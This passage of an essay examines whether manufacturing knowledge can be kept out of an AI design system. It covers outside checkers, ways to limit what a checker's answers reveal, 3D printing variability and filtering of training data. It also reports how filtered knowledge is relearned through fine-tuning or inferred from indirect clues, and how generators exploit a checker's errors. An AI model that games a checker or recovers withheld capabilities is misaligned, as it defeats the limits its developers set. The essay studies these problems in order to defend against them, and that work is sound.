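*Directly optimizing for synthesizability in generative molecular design using retrosynthesis models* (Guo and Schwaller, 2025) trained a molecule generator using feedback from synthesis planners, with 1,000 calls allowed per run. Runs with the planner AiZynthFinder took about two and a half hours each, and roughly 90% of the molecules they produced with good predicted binding to the target protein had a synthesis route.

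They also tried a much faster check, the synthetic accessibility (SA) score, which rates a molecule partly by how common its chemical groups are in databases. The generator could make 3,000 calls using the SA score in the time that 1,000 planner calls took, and the planner then checked the results. For drug-like molecules, using the SA score produced many more designs that could be made.

The result reversed for organic semiconductors. The SA score barely correlated with whether the planner could find a route, and 1,000 planner calls produced more makeable molecules than 2,000 calls with the score. When Guo and Schwaller counted only molecules with the right electronic properties, the planner's advantage was statistically significant for just one of four ingredient stocks. A general rule of thumb therefore seems good enough only for designs like those it came from.

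Another of their experiments is more worrying for engineering-only AI. They took 248,188 molecules, removed every one for which the planner could find a synthesis route, and trained a new generator on the remaining 98,110. As expected, most of its molecules had no route. They then trained it for 56 seconds on 500 SA scores, after which almost all of its molecules had one. A developer who removed manufacturing knowledge from the training data could therefore lose much of the benefit by training against a checker later. However, the generator regained a general tendency towards makeable molecules, not knowledge of any particular supplier's catalogue.

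*TANGO* (Guo and Schwaller, 2026) came closer to teaching a model a list. It required each synthesis route to use at least one ingredient from a set of 100, chosen from a stock of 17.7 million. After 10,000 planner calls, Guo and Schwaller sampled 1,000 molecules from each trained model, which takes about five seconds and no further planner calls. Nine of the ten models produced molecules whose routes used an ingredient from the set, while the original model produced none. The training had put only a small part of the list into the parameters. Each run used about two of the 100 ingredients on average, because a model that found a high-reward ingredient kept using it.

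Optimising designs hard against a checker also exploits the checker's mistakes. When Guo and Schwaller rewarded their earlier generator only for predicted binding, it produced large, greasy molecules that scored well but were useless as drugs. They acknowledge that many of the routes their planners suggest would probably fail in a laboratory. A design system trained against a flawed machining checker might similarly learn to produce parts that pass the check but no shop can make.

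Resetting the system prevents it from learning from the checker's answers only if the developer never trains on them, and some memories can survive a reset. George and colleagues' system stores its past analyses and retrieves similar ones when it receives a new part, so it can accumulate lessons such as "teardrops are unreliable on holes wider than 50 mm". These records are kept outside the model, and an operator could delete them. If every design in Drexler's catalogue of earlier designs has passed the same shop's checker, later copies of the system can also infer some of the shop's limits from the catalogue.

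### Reducing the leak

An operator could make the checker's answers less precise. If the checker rounded each limit up to the next half millimetre, each limit would have ten possible values instead of 98, and forty limits would contain about 133 bits instead of 265. But rounding up would use more material. A wall that the shop could make 1.05 mm thick would have to be 1.5 mm, 43% thicker.

In the *TANGO* experiments, a yes-or-no reward (1 or 0) for using a required ingredient was far less reliable than a graded reward that measured how close the route came to using it. The graded reward depended half on the overall similarity between a molecule in the route and the required ingredient, and half on how many atoms they had in common. With it, the models found an average of about 2,100 suitable molecules per run.

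Pooling rules over many shops hides the details of each one. If the checker accepted a part only when nine shops in ten could make it, the system would learn what ordinary shops have in common but lose the designs that need an unusual shop, such as those with the very deep holes that Hubs lists as feasible but does not recommend. A marketplace can instead accept any part that at least one of its suppliers will make. This keeps more designs available, though some of the parts will be expensive or slow to arrive.

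A cap on questions bounds how much information can leak. Twenty yes-or-no answers can reveal at most 20 bits, less than a tenth of the information in forty limits. Such a cap might not affect agents that revise one part at a time, because Barkley and colleagues' agent never needed more than three accepted-or-rejected submissions and *MillBill* stops after three attempts. However, both receive detailed feedback and would probably need more attempts with only yes-or-no answers. The molecule generators, which needed 1,000 to 10,000 calls, could not work under this cap. The system's memory must also be reset between tasks, since otherwise it could collect answers to 280 questions over fourteen tasks.

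The operator can avoid returning any answers by giving the finished design to a separate repair tool. The tool would thicken walls and round corners until the shop could make the part, then send it straight to production. The design system would receive no information about the shop. But the repair tool may not account for what the part is for. Turning a round hole into a teardrop is harmless in a birdhouse, but it could ruin a hole that has to hold a bearing. On a complicated assembly, the tool would do much of the design work, as a workshop does when it adapts someone else's drawing.

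### Does the checker solve the problem?

The design system and the checker together still contain the knowledge needed to make the part. Anyone who can question the checker freely can use that knowledge, so the arrangement protects only against what the design system could do on its own. This protection is still useful when the checker is an ordinary program with a table of cutters, because the program cannot plan anything. It is less useful with a commercial quoting service, because the operator can't inspect the service's software, which also draws on data about suppliers and customers.

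Finding a buildable design may also take too many attempts. Before Guo and Schwaller added the reward for required ingredients, ten runs of 10,000 calls produced four suitable molecules in total, or one per 25,000 calls. At two minutes per check, 25,000 checks would take about five weeks.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The model could change about 1,650 dimensions but had only 15 simulations, each lasting about two hours. One classical method needs a simulation for every dimension, plus one more, before it can start, which would take about 138 days for the stent.

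GPT-6 Astra reduced the strain in the most strained bends by 32%. Three quarters of the improvement came from its first three designs, which it proposed after seeing only the results for the original stent. Starostina and colleagues attribute its first idea to prior knowledge and the later improvements to the simulations. When they shuffled the strain figures between bends to test whether the model used the results, it stopped aiming its changes at the bends that were actually under most strain. In a smaller, four-dimensional problem, a good classical optimiser was competitive with the model.

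Most of the knowledge that helped with the stent was presumably about mechanics, which an engineering-only system would keep. It would lack conventions, which are much harder to find by trial and error. Suppose it needs the pitch of a standard M12 bolt and has only the range of possible values, 0.5 to 3.5 mm in steps of 0.05 mm. If the checker reports only whether the bolt fits the nuts in stock, each wrong guess rules out one of 61 possibilities, so finding the pitch takes about 31 guesses on average. If the system also has to guess which of seven widths the nut has, and the checker tests both guesses together, the average rises to 214.

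An answer of "too coarse" or "too fine" would cut the search for the pitch to six questions, but a table of bolt sizes would make the search unnecessary. It makes more sense to put standard parts in a table and use the checker for limits such as wall thickness, where the designer can learn from a near miss which way to adjust the design.

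## 3D printing and other general-purpose fabrication

If every workshop had a machine that could make nearly any shape, a designer could send out a file without knowing who would build the part. A metal 3D printer is fairly close to such a machine. It can make the bracket's pocket with almost square corners, without a milling cutter, spark-erosion machine or plate of the right thickness. But it still needs a suitable powder, a laser adjusted for that powder, and people to finish the part.

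### From file to finished part

Laser powder bed fusion is the most widely used way of printing metal. *Accelerating Process Development for 3D Printing of New Metal Alloys* (2024) describes how a laser melts powder where the part should be solid, a recoater spreads a fresh layer on top, and the cycle repeats. The finished part sits in loose powder, attached to a thick metal plate.

Before printing, an operator chooses which way up the part will stand, and software slices it into layers. The part has to fit inside the build volume. According to DailyCADCAM, this is 830 × 830 × 1,250 mm for the HBD 800, one of the largest printers of this type.

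The designer also has to consider overhangs, because the part of a layer that sticks out beyond the one below has only loose powder under it. Powder conducts heat poorly, so metal melted on top of it overheats and sags. If a surface slopes at an angle α from the horizontal and each layer is t thick, every layer sticks out by t/tan α. With 0.06 mm layers, that is 0.06 mm at 45° but 0.34 mm at 10°. Designers commonly keep surfaces steeper than about 45° or add supports, which are thin props printed along with the part. Walls also cannot be thinner than a single track of melted metal.

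Then someone has to choose the laser settings. A common summary is the energy delivered to each cubic millimetre of powder:

E = P/(v × h × t)

Here P is the laser's power, v is its speed, h is the distance between neighbouring tracks and t is again the layer thickness. *Unveiling Processing–Property Relationships in Laser Powder Bed Fusion* (2024) lists the results for a long series of small samples, including these four:

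| Power | Speed | Track spacing | Layer | Energy per mm³ | Porosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 W | 815 mm/s | 0.088 mm | 0.060 mm | 87.1 J | 0% |
| 150 W | 675 mm/s | 0.096 mm | 0.060 mm | 38.6 J | 0.07% |
| 145 W | 895 mm/s | 0.074 mm | 0.060 mm | 36.5 J | 1.27% |
| 85 W | 1,215 mm/s | 0.077 mm | 0.069 mm | 13.2 J | 28.7% |

The last sample was more than a quarter empty space. The middle two received almost the same energy, but one was 17 times as porous as the other, so no single number describes a printer's settings the way λ described a chip factory. Printing companies have to find good settings by experiment. *Development of Laser-Based Powder Bed Fusion Process Parameters and Scanning Strategy* proposes a standard procedure for doing this with new alloys, new machines and untested combinations of the two.

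After printing, workers shake or blow out the loose powder, which is difficult in long, narrow channels. Each layer shrinks as it cools, and the resulting stress can bend the part when they cut it off the plate, so they usually heat it in a furnace first. They also have to remove the supports, so the designer can only put supports where a tool can reach. Printed surfaces are rough, so a machinist normally has to finish threads and sealing faces, and may also have to drill the bracket's bolt holes.

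Inspection and certification come last. X-ray scans can find pores and trapped powder, though thick metal blocks the rays. *Characterizing Mechanical Property Variability in Ti6Al4V produced by Laser Powder Bed Fusion* (Arola, Ramulu and colleagues, 2025), a project monitored by the FAA, lists "machine qualification" as a concern for aircraft parts. Aerospace customers usually approve a particular machine with its powder and settings fixed, so moving a job to another printer of the same model can mean repeating the tests.

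| | Set by physics | Set by the machine model | Set by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang angle | Metal sags over loose powder | Range of layer thicknesses | Settings used |
| Thinnest wall | One melted track | Width of the laser spot | Settings used |
| Build volume | | Size of the chamber | Models owned |
| Powder | Some alloys crack as they cool | Alloys it can handle | Stock, source and previous use |
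| Laser settings | Energy needed to melt the metal | Maximum power and speed | Values chosen, calibration |
| Heat treatment | Stress left by cooling | | Furnace and schedule |
| Support removal | A tool has to reach | | Tools and labour |
| Inspection | Thick metal blocks X-rays | | Scanners available |
| Certification | | | Machines and settings approved |

Printing frees the designer from much of this knowledge, even though the supplier column has an entry in every row, because most of those entries can stay with the printing company. The designer needs to know the smallest overhang angle, the thinnest wall and channel, the maximum size, and the strength of the finished metal, but not the laser's speed. This list is shorter than the one for milling and drilling, though the strength figure is its least reliable item.

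### The same file on different printers

NIST, the US standards institute, has helped to measure how much printed metal varies between companies. In one study, participants printed nickel-alloy test bars on six machines from the same vendor. Along with the build files, NIST sent them a manufacturing plan, drawings with build instructions, powder that it had analysed for particle size, and a blank form for recording how they controlled the process.

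An earlier study in the series used a cobalt-chromium alloy. When the researchers pulled the bars apart, the results differed significantly more between participants than among the six bars on one participant's plate. A designer who knows the alloy and the process therefore still lacks some information about the metal without knowing who will print the part. A customer who sends only a file controls less than NIST did, so the results will probably vary more between shops.

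Powder is one reason two printers of the same model can differ. In *Powder reuse and variability in laser powder bed fusion additive manufacturing*, Montelione, Schur and colleagues (2025) studied six EOS M290 printers at six sites, using one lot of titanium-alloy powder and the same sequence of six builds on each. Much of the powder in a build never melts, and companies reuse it. The number of times they have reused it is part of the supplier state, and no machine specification includes it.

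Plastic printing gives a better idea of how large the errors can be. For *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026), the printer maker Formlabs supplied nylon test bars that its own printing service had made on its own machines. The bars in ordinary white nylon came close to the company's data sheet, but some properties of the glass-filled nylon bars were up to 30% worse than the data sheet listed. The most likely explanation is that the service printed those bars standing up, so the test pulled the layers apart. A designer can prevent that by specifying the orientation. Position on the print bed is harder to control, and in a third nylon the bars got steadily worse from one side of the bed to the other.

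Data sheets for metal don't necessarily give more protection. *Mechanical Properties of Austenitic Stainless Steel Made by Additive Manufacturing* discusses a data sheet that lists typical strengths to within 50 MPa but doesn't define that margin. The manufacturer guarantees neither the typical strengths nor the minimum ones.

Designers can allow for the variation by adding metal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a printed alloy has an average strength of 600 MPa, with a standard deviation of 10 MPa among bars from one company and 20 MPa among the companies' averages. For a known, typical company, a cautious designer might subtract three standard deviations and count on 570 MPa. If the company is unknown, the two sources of variation combine to √(10² + 20²), or about 22 MPa, and the designer can count on only 533 MPa. The part then needs about 7% more metal across its loaded section.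 Vendor-neutral chip rules involve the same trade-off, but with a larger penalty than in this example.

Extra thickness only works if someone has measured the spread, which is a large job. *Large‐scale interlaboratory study along the entire process chain* used 32 research institutions to test six powders, and still describes consistent results as a challenge for the industry. Extra thickness also does little about a stray pore that starts a crack, or powder stuck in a cooling channel.

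### A printer that prints printers

If printing removed the need for suppliers, a printer should be able to make another printer. RepRap, a project based at the University of Bath, set out to build a printer that could do this. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) calls the machine a "replicating rapid prototyper". It builds objects from melted plastic, and the project's stated goal is a machine whose owner can cheaply and easily make another for somebody else.

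The RepRap never made all of its own parts. The project called anything the machine needs but can't make a "vitamin", because animals likewise have to get most vitamins from food. RepRap's *Category:Vitamin* page lists bolts and other fasteners, grease, motors, wiring, circuit boards, chips and the power supply.

Printed plastic parts made up 48% of the components in the first two models, Darwin and Mendel. The project's website gives a figure of 70%. The two figures may count different things. For example, excluding fasteners would raise 48% to 70% if they made up 31% of the parts. The share by mass or cost would also differ, because a motor weighs and costs much more than a plastic clip.

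Some vitamins are difficult to print but not impossible. The project has printed electrical circuits experimentally and hoped to move on to transistors. Chips are much harder, because even the student chips of 1979 had lines 5 µm wide, 80 times finer than the 0.4 mm nozzle of a typical plastic printer. The machine could never print its own nozzle from the plastic it uses, because the nozzle has to stay solid at a temperature that melts the plastic. Most of the other vitamins are on the list because of their materials. A plastic printer can reproduce the shape of a motor, but plastic won't conduct current or become magnetic.

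RepRap's designers needed to know about suppliers, even though the machine was meant to make people less dependent on industry. They used skate bearings because sports shops sell them as spares. The printed parts had to fit these bearings, which therefore determined some of the machine's dimensions.

### Noyron's rocket engines

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has gone further than most in sending software-generated designs straight to a printer. Its program, Noyron, designs rocket engines. Co-founder Lin Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media (2026) that Noyron consists of algorithms, physics and rules written by people, rather than a statistical model like ChatGPT, and that the same input always gives the same output. If Kayser's description is right, an auditor could read all of Noyron's manufacturing knowledge line by line, which nobody can do with a neural network.

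Some of that knowledge comes from the user. Davies's 2023 article *3D printing is a science experiment right now* describes an early version of the rocket software, whose inputs included manufacturing constraints such as wall thickness and overhang angle as well as thrust and chamber pressure. To switch printers, the user therefore changed some of those numbers. The title is Kayser's description of the industry, which at the time still relied on people with vacuum cleaners and forklifts.

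The best evidence about what the software lacked comes from its first engine test, on 14 June 2024, which a journalist attended for TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024). The engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen to produce 5 kN of thrust. The German company AMCM had printed it in copper alloy as two pieces, on an EOS M 290, and the University of Sheffield had machined them. Several problems had nothing to do with rocket theory:

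- Someone had told LEAP 71 to make every hole 10% smaller, to leave metal for machining. Co-founder Josefine Lissner learned at the test site that some holes hadn't needed it, because a machinist could have cut threads in them directly.
- A few outlets sat at 105 degrees. A Sheffield engineer pointed out that 90 degrees would have halved the machining time with little effect on performance.
- The cooling channels narrowed to 0.8 mm. One person there distrusted anything below about 1.5 mm, because of the difficulty of getting powder out. Nobody had scanned the engine to check, so the team cleaned it in an ultrasonic bath and blew air through it.
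- In the first flow test, only 0.583 kg per second got through, 13% below the target of 0.67. A second test reached 0.654. The team suspected debris and rough channel walls.

The engine then fired for 3.5 seconds and again for 12 seconds, and an inspection afterwards found no damage. That is impressive for a first attempt, but it doesn't show that the design needed no knowledge of workshops. The University of Sheffield repeats the claim that Noyron worked "without human intervention", but it also credits its own team's guidance for the engine working first time. Lissner got practical advice from that team while writing the code.

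LEAP 71 then changed the channel geometry that Noyron generates. The change was sensible, but a correction prompted by one company's rough copper now affects engines that other companies will print. Test data can bring configuration-dependent rules into a design program even when its developers intend to encode general physics.

Later engines came from other printers:

| Engine | Printed by | Result |
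|---|---|---|
| 5 kN, kerosene | AMCM, on an EOS M 290 | Two burns, no damage |
| 5 kN aerospike, kerosene | Aconity3D, on an AconityMIDI+ | Fired successfully at the first attempt |
| 20 kN, methane | Aconity3D | Ran steadily at its intended thrust |
| 20 kN aerospike, methane | Aconity3D | One burn, reaching full chamber pressure |
| 200 kN aerospike, methane | HBD, on an HBD 800 | Not yet fired in October 2026 |

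An aerospike is an engine whose exhaust expands along a central spike instead of inside a bell-shaped nozzle, which keeps it efficient at different altitudes. Fraunhofer ILT, a partner in the project, reported the result for the small aerospike in *AI-engineered, additively manufactured copper aerospike engine*. Although the engine was printed as a single piece, it passed through several organisations. Aconity3D printed it, Solukon removed the powder, Fraunhofer heat-treated the copper to give it the necessary strength and conductivity, and Sheffield prepared it for firing.

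The two 20 kN results come from TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines*, which relies largely on information from the company. Start-up problems limited the aerospike to one burn, so Kayser's statement to 3D ADEPT Media that every new engine had worked is slightly overstated.

The largest engine is for a rocket planned by the start-up Aspire Space. In March, Aspire Space (2026) announced that the Chinese company HBD had printed the metre-tall engine in one piece from Inconel 718, a nickel alloy, in 289 hours and on the first build. Aspire Space promised test firings later in the year. On 12 October, Marín (2026) wrote in *Oryx, el cohete reutilizable de Aspire Space* that the tests were still to come, possibly at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. The print shows that HBD can produce the engine's shape, but not yet that the engine works.

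Noyron is fairly good evidence that one set of design rules can serve several printers when an operator supplies the limits. It provides little evidence about whether a single file would work equally well on two of them, because the engines differed in size, shape and material. For large parts, the designer may also need to know which printers suppliers have. According to a company release carried by Zawya, the nozzle of a still larger LEAP 71 engine needs a build height of about 1.6 m. The nozzle would not fit upright in the HBD 800, so its designer must either know that someone owns a taller printer or divide the nozzle into pieces.

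### The universal fabricator

The claim about printing would be true without qualification if every workshop had an identical universal fabricator, a hypothetical machine that could make any solid shape from one fixed feedstock, always to the same accuracy and strength. The supplier state would then be the same everywhere, so a design would not need to include any information about its maker.

A designer would then need only the machine's specification: its build volume, the smallest feature it can make, its accuracy, the properties of the finished material, and the time and energy it uses per kilogram. This knowledge would still depend on people's choices, such as the size of the build chamber. But it would fit on a page, name no companies, and stay correct until the machines changed.

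Standardizing on one feedstock would greatly reduce performance. LEAP 71 used copper alloys for most of the engines above and Inconel for the largest. Copper alloys of this kind conduct heat more than twenty times as well as Inconel, but Inconel is much stronger when hot. A fabricator that used only one of them would make some parts poorly, and neither is suitable for a magnet or a chip. Allowing more feedstocks solves this, but the designer then again needs a list of what each workshop stocks.

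The fabricator's products would also have to work with things it didn't make, so a new pump would have to screw onto existing pipes. Legal limits would still apply, such as the maximum weight for a drone. Waiting times wouldn't disappear either, because identical machines can have different queues.

The rest of the institutional knowledge would move to whoever kept the fabricators running. They would have to find feedstock, pay for electricity and buy replacement lasers, pumps and filters, much as a RepRap owner has to find motors. Designers would not see much of this work, but their designs would depend on it. If the feedstock supplier changed how it made its powder, the operator would have to notice before the strength listed on the specification sheet became wrong, because the error would affect every part designed from that sheet at once.

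## What a model learns from engineering data, and what filtering removes

Parts tables, outside checkers and general-purpose printers all keep manufacturing knowledge outside the design system, but they protect very little if the system has already learned that knowledge in training. A developer who wanted to prevent this would use data filtering, which means removing material on a subject from the training data. Filtering works fairly well for medicine, but engineering drawings are harder to filter because the facts the developer wants to remove are often the dimensions of the parts.

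### What an engineering archive contains

A drawing of the bracket holds much more than its shape:

| Part of the file | Example | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Plate 6.35 mm thick | Which sizes merchants stock |
| Units | Inches | Where the supplier probably is |
| Title block (the box that identifies the drawing) | Company, drafter, approver, date | Who works where, and who approves what |
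| Part number | A bearing's catalogue number | Who makes the bearing |
| Tolerance | ±0.02 mm on one hole | How accurately the shop works |
| Material | A trade name for an alloy | Which alloys are on sale |
| Revision note | "Corner radius increased at supplier's request" | What a supplier could not do |

A developer can delete the title block, part numbers and notes without changing the part. Deleting tolerances and materials removes more useful information. In *Learning the manufacturing capabilities of machining and finishing processes*, Zhao and Melkote (2024) trained a neural network on design and manufacturing data to learn what each process can do. By varying its inputs, they found that it needed data on part quality to learn about finishing processes, and that data on materials helped further. This makes sense because grinding a shaft makes it smoother and more accurate but hardly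 changes its shape. Deleting the tolerances would therefore hide what finishing shops can do, but a design model trained without them would struggle to specify a shaft that fits its bearing.

### Archives of parts that worked

Deleting all the text from engineering data still leaves shapes that somebody managed to make. Ballegeer and Benoit call this survivorship bias, because companies rarely archive designs that failed.

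Suppose a shop's smallest cutter leaves a 3 mm corner radius, and its archive holds 1,000 pockets with radii spread evenly between 3 and 6 mm. On average, the smallest radius in the archive will be 0.003 mm above the shop's limit. A model trained to draw similar pockets will almost never draw a 2 mm corner radius, even though no file includes information about a cutter.

The archive does not record why small corners are missing. The shop may not own the cutter for them, or its customers may never have needed them, and a model trained only on successes cannot easily distinguish the two cases. Ballegeer and Benoit also warn that models trained on such archives may underestimate the cost of making a poor design, because the archived designs have already been improved.

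A network can still learn to reject bad parts from good examples alone. In *Automated manufacturability analysis and machining process selection using deep generative model*, Yan and Melkote trained one on 800 parts for a lathe, which spins the part against a cutting tool, and 80 for a milling machine. Part of the network learned to compress each shape and redraw it, and another part learned to judge how closely the copy matched the original. The network redraws unfamiliar kinds of shapes poorly, so a poor match suggests that neither machine can make the part. The system was right about manufacturability in every test and chose the right machine 89% of the time.

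The perfect score probably overstates the network's ability. The good parts came from a public collection of bearings, gears and similar components, while a CAD macro generated the bad ones, so the network may have partly learned to tell the two collections apart. It also learned the general capabilities of lathes and milling machines, not those of a particular shop.

Georgia Tech describes a model that learns manufacturing capabilities from unlabeled parts. It could help customers on an online marketplace find a manufacturer without everyone's parts being pooled in one database. If finished parts can help match a job with a manufacturer, removing company names from an archive does not remove all its information about suppliers.

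### Inferring what the developer removed

A developer might delete every statement of a fact but leave clues to it in thousands of other files. In *Connecting the Dots* (June 2024), Treutlein and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that a language model could combine such clues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on distances from known cities to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, replacing those five names with labels such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the labelled one, and the researchers added random errors to the distances.

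One distance cannot identify a city, but three are normally enough to fix a point on a globe. When asked what a label stood for, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They also gave the right local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

The same models did worse on other tasks. After training on the inputs and outputs of labelled functions, they could write down simple formulas such as x + 14 but struggled with more complicated ones. When the data mixed two functions without labels, they did better than guessing but still performed poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that mattered for safety, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested.

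Another experiment, *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), found almost no ability of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on facts about invented people, for example that one person was born in 2000 and that another was born in the same year. When asked for the second person's birth year, the model was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among 20 years. Putting the two facts side by side in the training text raised this to 6%, while putting them in the prompt raised it to 100%. Across six kinds of puzzle, scores after training on the facts stayed within three percentage points of chance.

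The two results are compatible. GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 clues for each city and had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, while the smaller model had a few statements about people who appeared nowhere else in its training. Hu and colleagues attribute the smaller model's failure mainly to trouble retrieving stored facts, especially relations between people.

Later results are also mixed. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. When shown examples of a chatbot's replies, the model could often identify the one that always replied in German, but it mostly failed to name the other two. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts for a birth-year puzzle in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (short pieces of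 text), did not reliably beat a one-in-three guess. This limitation matters less for models that write out their reasoning, as most leading ones now do. Written reasoning also gives developers something to inspect.

Some models have generalised broadly from narrow data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. A general language model might similarly infer a period or a country from a list of old bolt sizes.

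### A model that has never heard of Paris

An engineering-only model would lack the names needed to draw such conclusions. From the distances, it could work out where City 50337 lies relative to the other cities, but it could not produce the word "Paris" or anything about French food. Similarly, it might learn that designs using 6.35 mm plate often also use 4.76 and 7.94 mm plate. This would let it design for suppliers who work in inches, but not identify them as companies or work out how to contact them. But a single invoice in a later prompt could supply the missing name.

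Some conventions can be recovered without any names. Before cutting a thread, a machinist drills a hole roughly as wide as the bolt's diameter minus the thread's pitch. If a developer deleted every pitch from an archive but left the holes, subtraction would nearly restore them:

| Bolt | Usual hole before threading | Diameter minus hole | Standard pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | 5.0 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
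| M8 | 6.8 mm | 1.2 mm | 1.25 mm |
| M10 | 8.5 mm | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| M12 | 10.2 mm | 1.8 mm | 1.75 mm |

The results for M8 and M12 are slightly off, but a system that guessed that the pitches rise in steps of 0.25 mm would get all four right. Drexler warned that the limits of this sort of inference could be extremely hard to judge.

Models trained from scratch learn grammar from indirect clues too. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, then estimated which remaining sentences had most helped the models learn it. They removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed a similar set of random sentences.

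For 14 of the 15 grammatical patterns, less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern. Dai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing all the direct examples generally had only modest effects. A filter that looks for text about a subject can therefore miss most of the text a model learns it from. However, grammar is unusually regular, and nobody could work out a supplier's telephone number from the rest of an archive. Thread pitches are easier to infer than a telephone number but harder than grammar.

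### How well filtering works

The best results for text come from medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained a classifier to mark medical tokens, so they could filter out a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and keep the rest of the document. In one version, the model still saw the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced the marked tokens with a blank marker.

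The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained on data with the marked tokens replaced, a model of this size predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other subjects. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced performance in biology less than filtering documents did.

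Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples that slip through, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They also note that their classifier looks for medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for the text that makes a model good at medicine. Filtering also may not stop a model from using facts in the prompt.

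Protein models are closer to an engineering-only system, because they train on protein sequences, which contain no text about people. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. For viral proteins, increasing model size improved predictions of mutation effects only 36% as much as it did without filtering.

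That remaining 36% suggests that non-viral proteins teach a model something about viruses. In the largest model, filtering made predictions much worse for the family of viruses that includes HIV but barely changed them for the family that includes influenza. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the removed proteins, which cost about $80 in computing time for the largest model.

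Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make such relearning harder. They removed the 20% of the text with the most medical content and trained on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they took one step to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text their largest models, with 1.03 billion parameters, then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

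| Method | Medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents, plus suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million tokens |

The improvement over removing documents is about 20-fold, with little effect on general performance. But 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen or twenty novels' worth of text, and 0.01% of the model's original training data. Glarou and Jaggi tested only medicine, used one original training run for each model, and do not claim that the trend continues in larger models or other subjects.

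Most of this work assumes that an attacker is trying to restore the removed knowledge. In engineering, the developer could restore it by accident, because training a filtered model on one shop's successful designs, or against that shop's checker, would fine-tune it on the material that the filter had removed.

### Why manufacturing is harder than medicine

Removing "6.35 mm" from a drawing leaves the plate's thickness unspecified, whereas a biology paper still makes sense without a sentence about catheters. The number is both part of the engineering and a fact about the supplier, so no token filter can delete one and keep the other.

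Training also strongly favors learning such facts. Suppose a design model must predict plate thicknesses between 4 and 8 mm, to the nearest 0.01 mm. If it treats all 401 values as equally likely, each prediction has 8.6 bits of uncertainty. If it has learned the seven sizes on the two stock lists used earlier, only 2.8 bits remain, a reduction of almost 6 bits for every plate in the archive. Knowledge of viruses gave the protein models no comparable advantage on other proteins, which is probably why removing it did so little harm.

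A developer could blur the sizes by changing each thickness at random by up to 5%, but averaging over a large archive would undo much of the blurring. The average of 10,000 plates that were originally 6.35 mm thick would still be within a few thousandths of a millimetre of that size. Overlap with 6 mm plates would make the original size harder to recover, but not impossible. GPT-3.5 was still able to identify Paris after Treutlein and colleagues added errors to their distances.

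A better option may be to include dimensions in the training data but not train the model to predict them. The model would place walls, ribs and holes, and a conventional optimiser would calculate their sizes from the loads. This removes most of the training pressure to memorise stock sizes. It also discards a lot of good engineering knowledge, because the ratio of a wall's height to its thickness reflects physics as well as the shop's cutters. The model could still learn some of the sizes as context for its other predictions, a risk that Rathi and Radford mention for their version of this method.

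Suppression would have a similar problem, because making a model worse at predicting one factory's drawings would also make it less likely to use the sound engineering in them.

### Synthetic parts

A developer could avoid archives altogether by writing a program to generate parts. The conventions in the data would then be the ones the programmer put there, and an auditor could read them in the code.

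Ballegeer and Benoit's sheet-metal generator, for example, bends each sheet at one of five common angles, with a preference for 90 degrees, and often adds flanges in symmetrical pairs. They chose these settings to reflect industrial practice. But sheet thickness can take any value between 2 and 6 mm, so a model trained on these parts would learn that right angles are common but not which thicknesses merchants sell.

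The pass-or-fail labels reflect one imaginary shop's punch and die. A developer could instead vary the tools from part to part and give the model their dimensions. The model would then have to learn how any set of tools restricts a part's shape, which is mostly physics, and an operator could later enter the dimensions of a real shop's tools. Ballegeer and Benoit suggest that describing the set-up to a model this way could help it work in other factories.

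The drawback is that the generated parts are less realistic. Ballegeer and Benoit cite studies in which networks trained on simple blocks with features cut into them did poorly on real CAD models. Real parts have odd combinations of features because they have to fit around other parts, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce those combinations.

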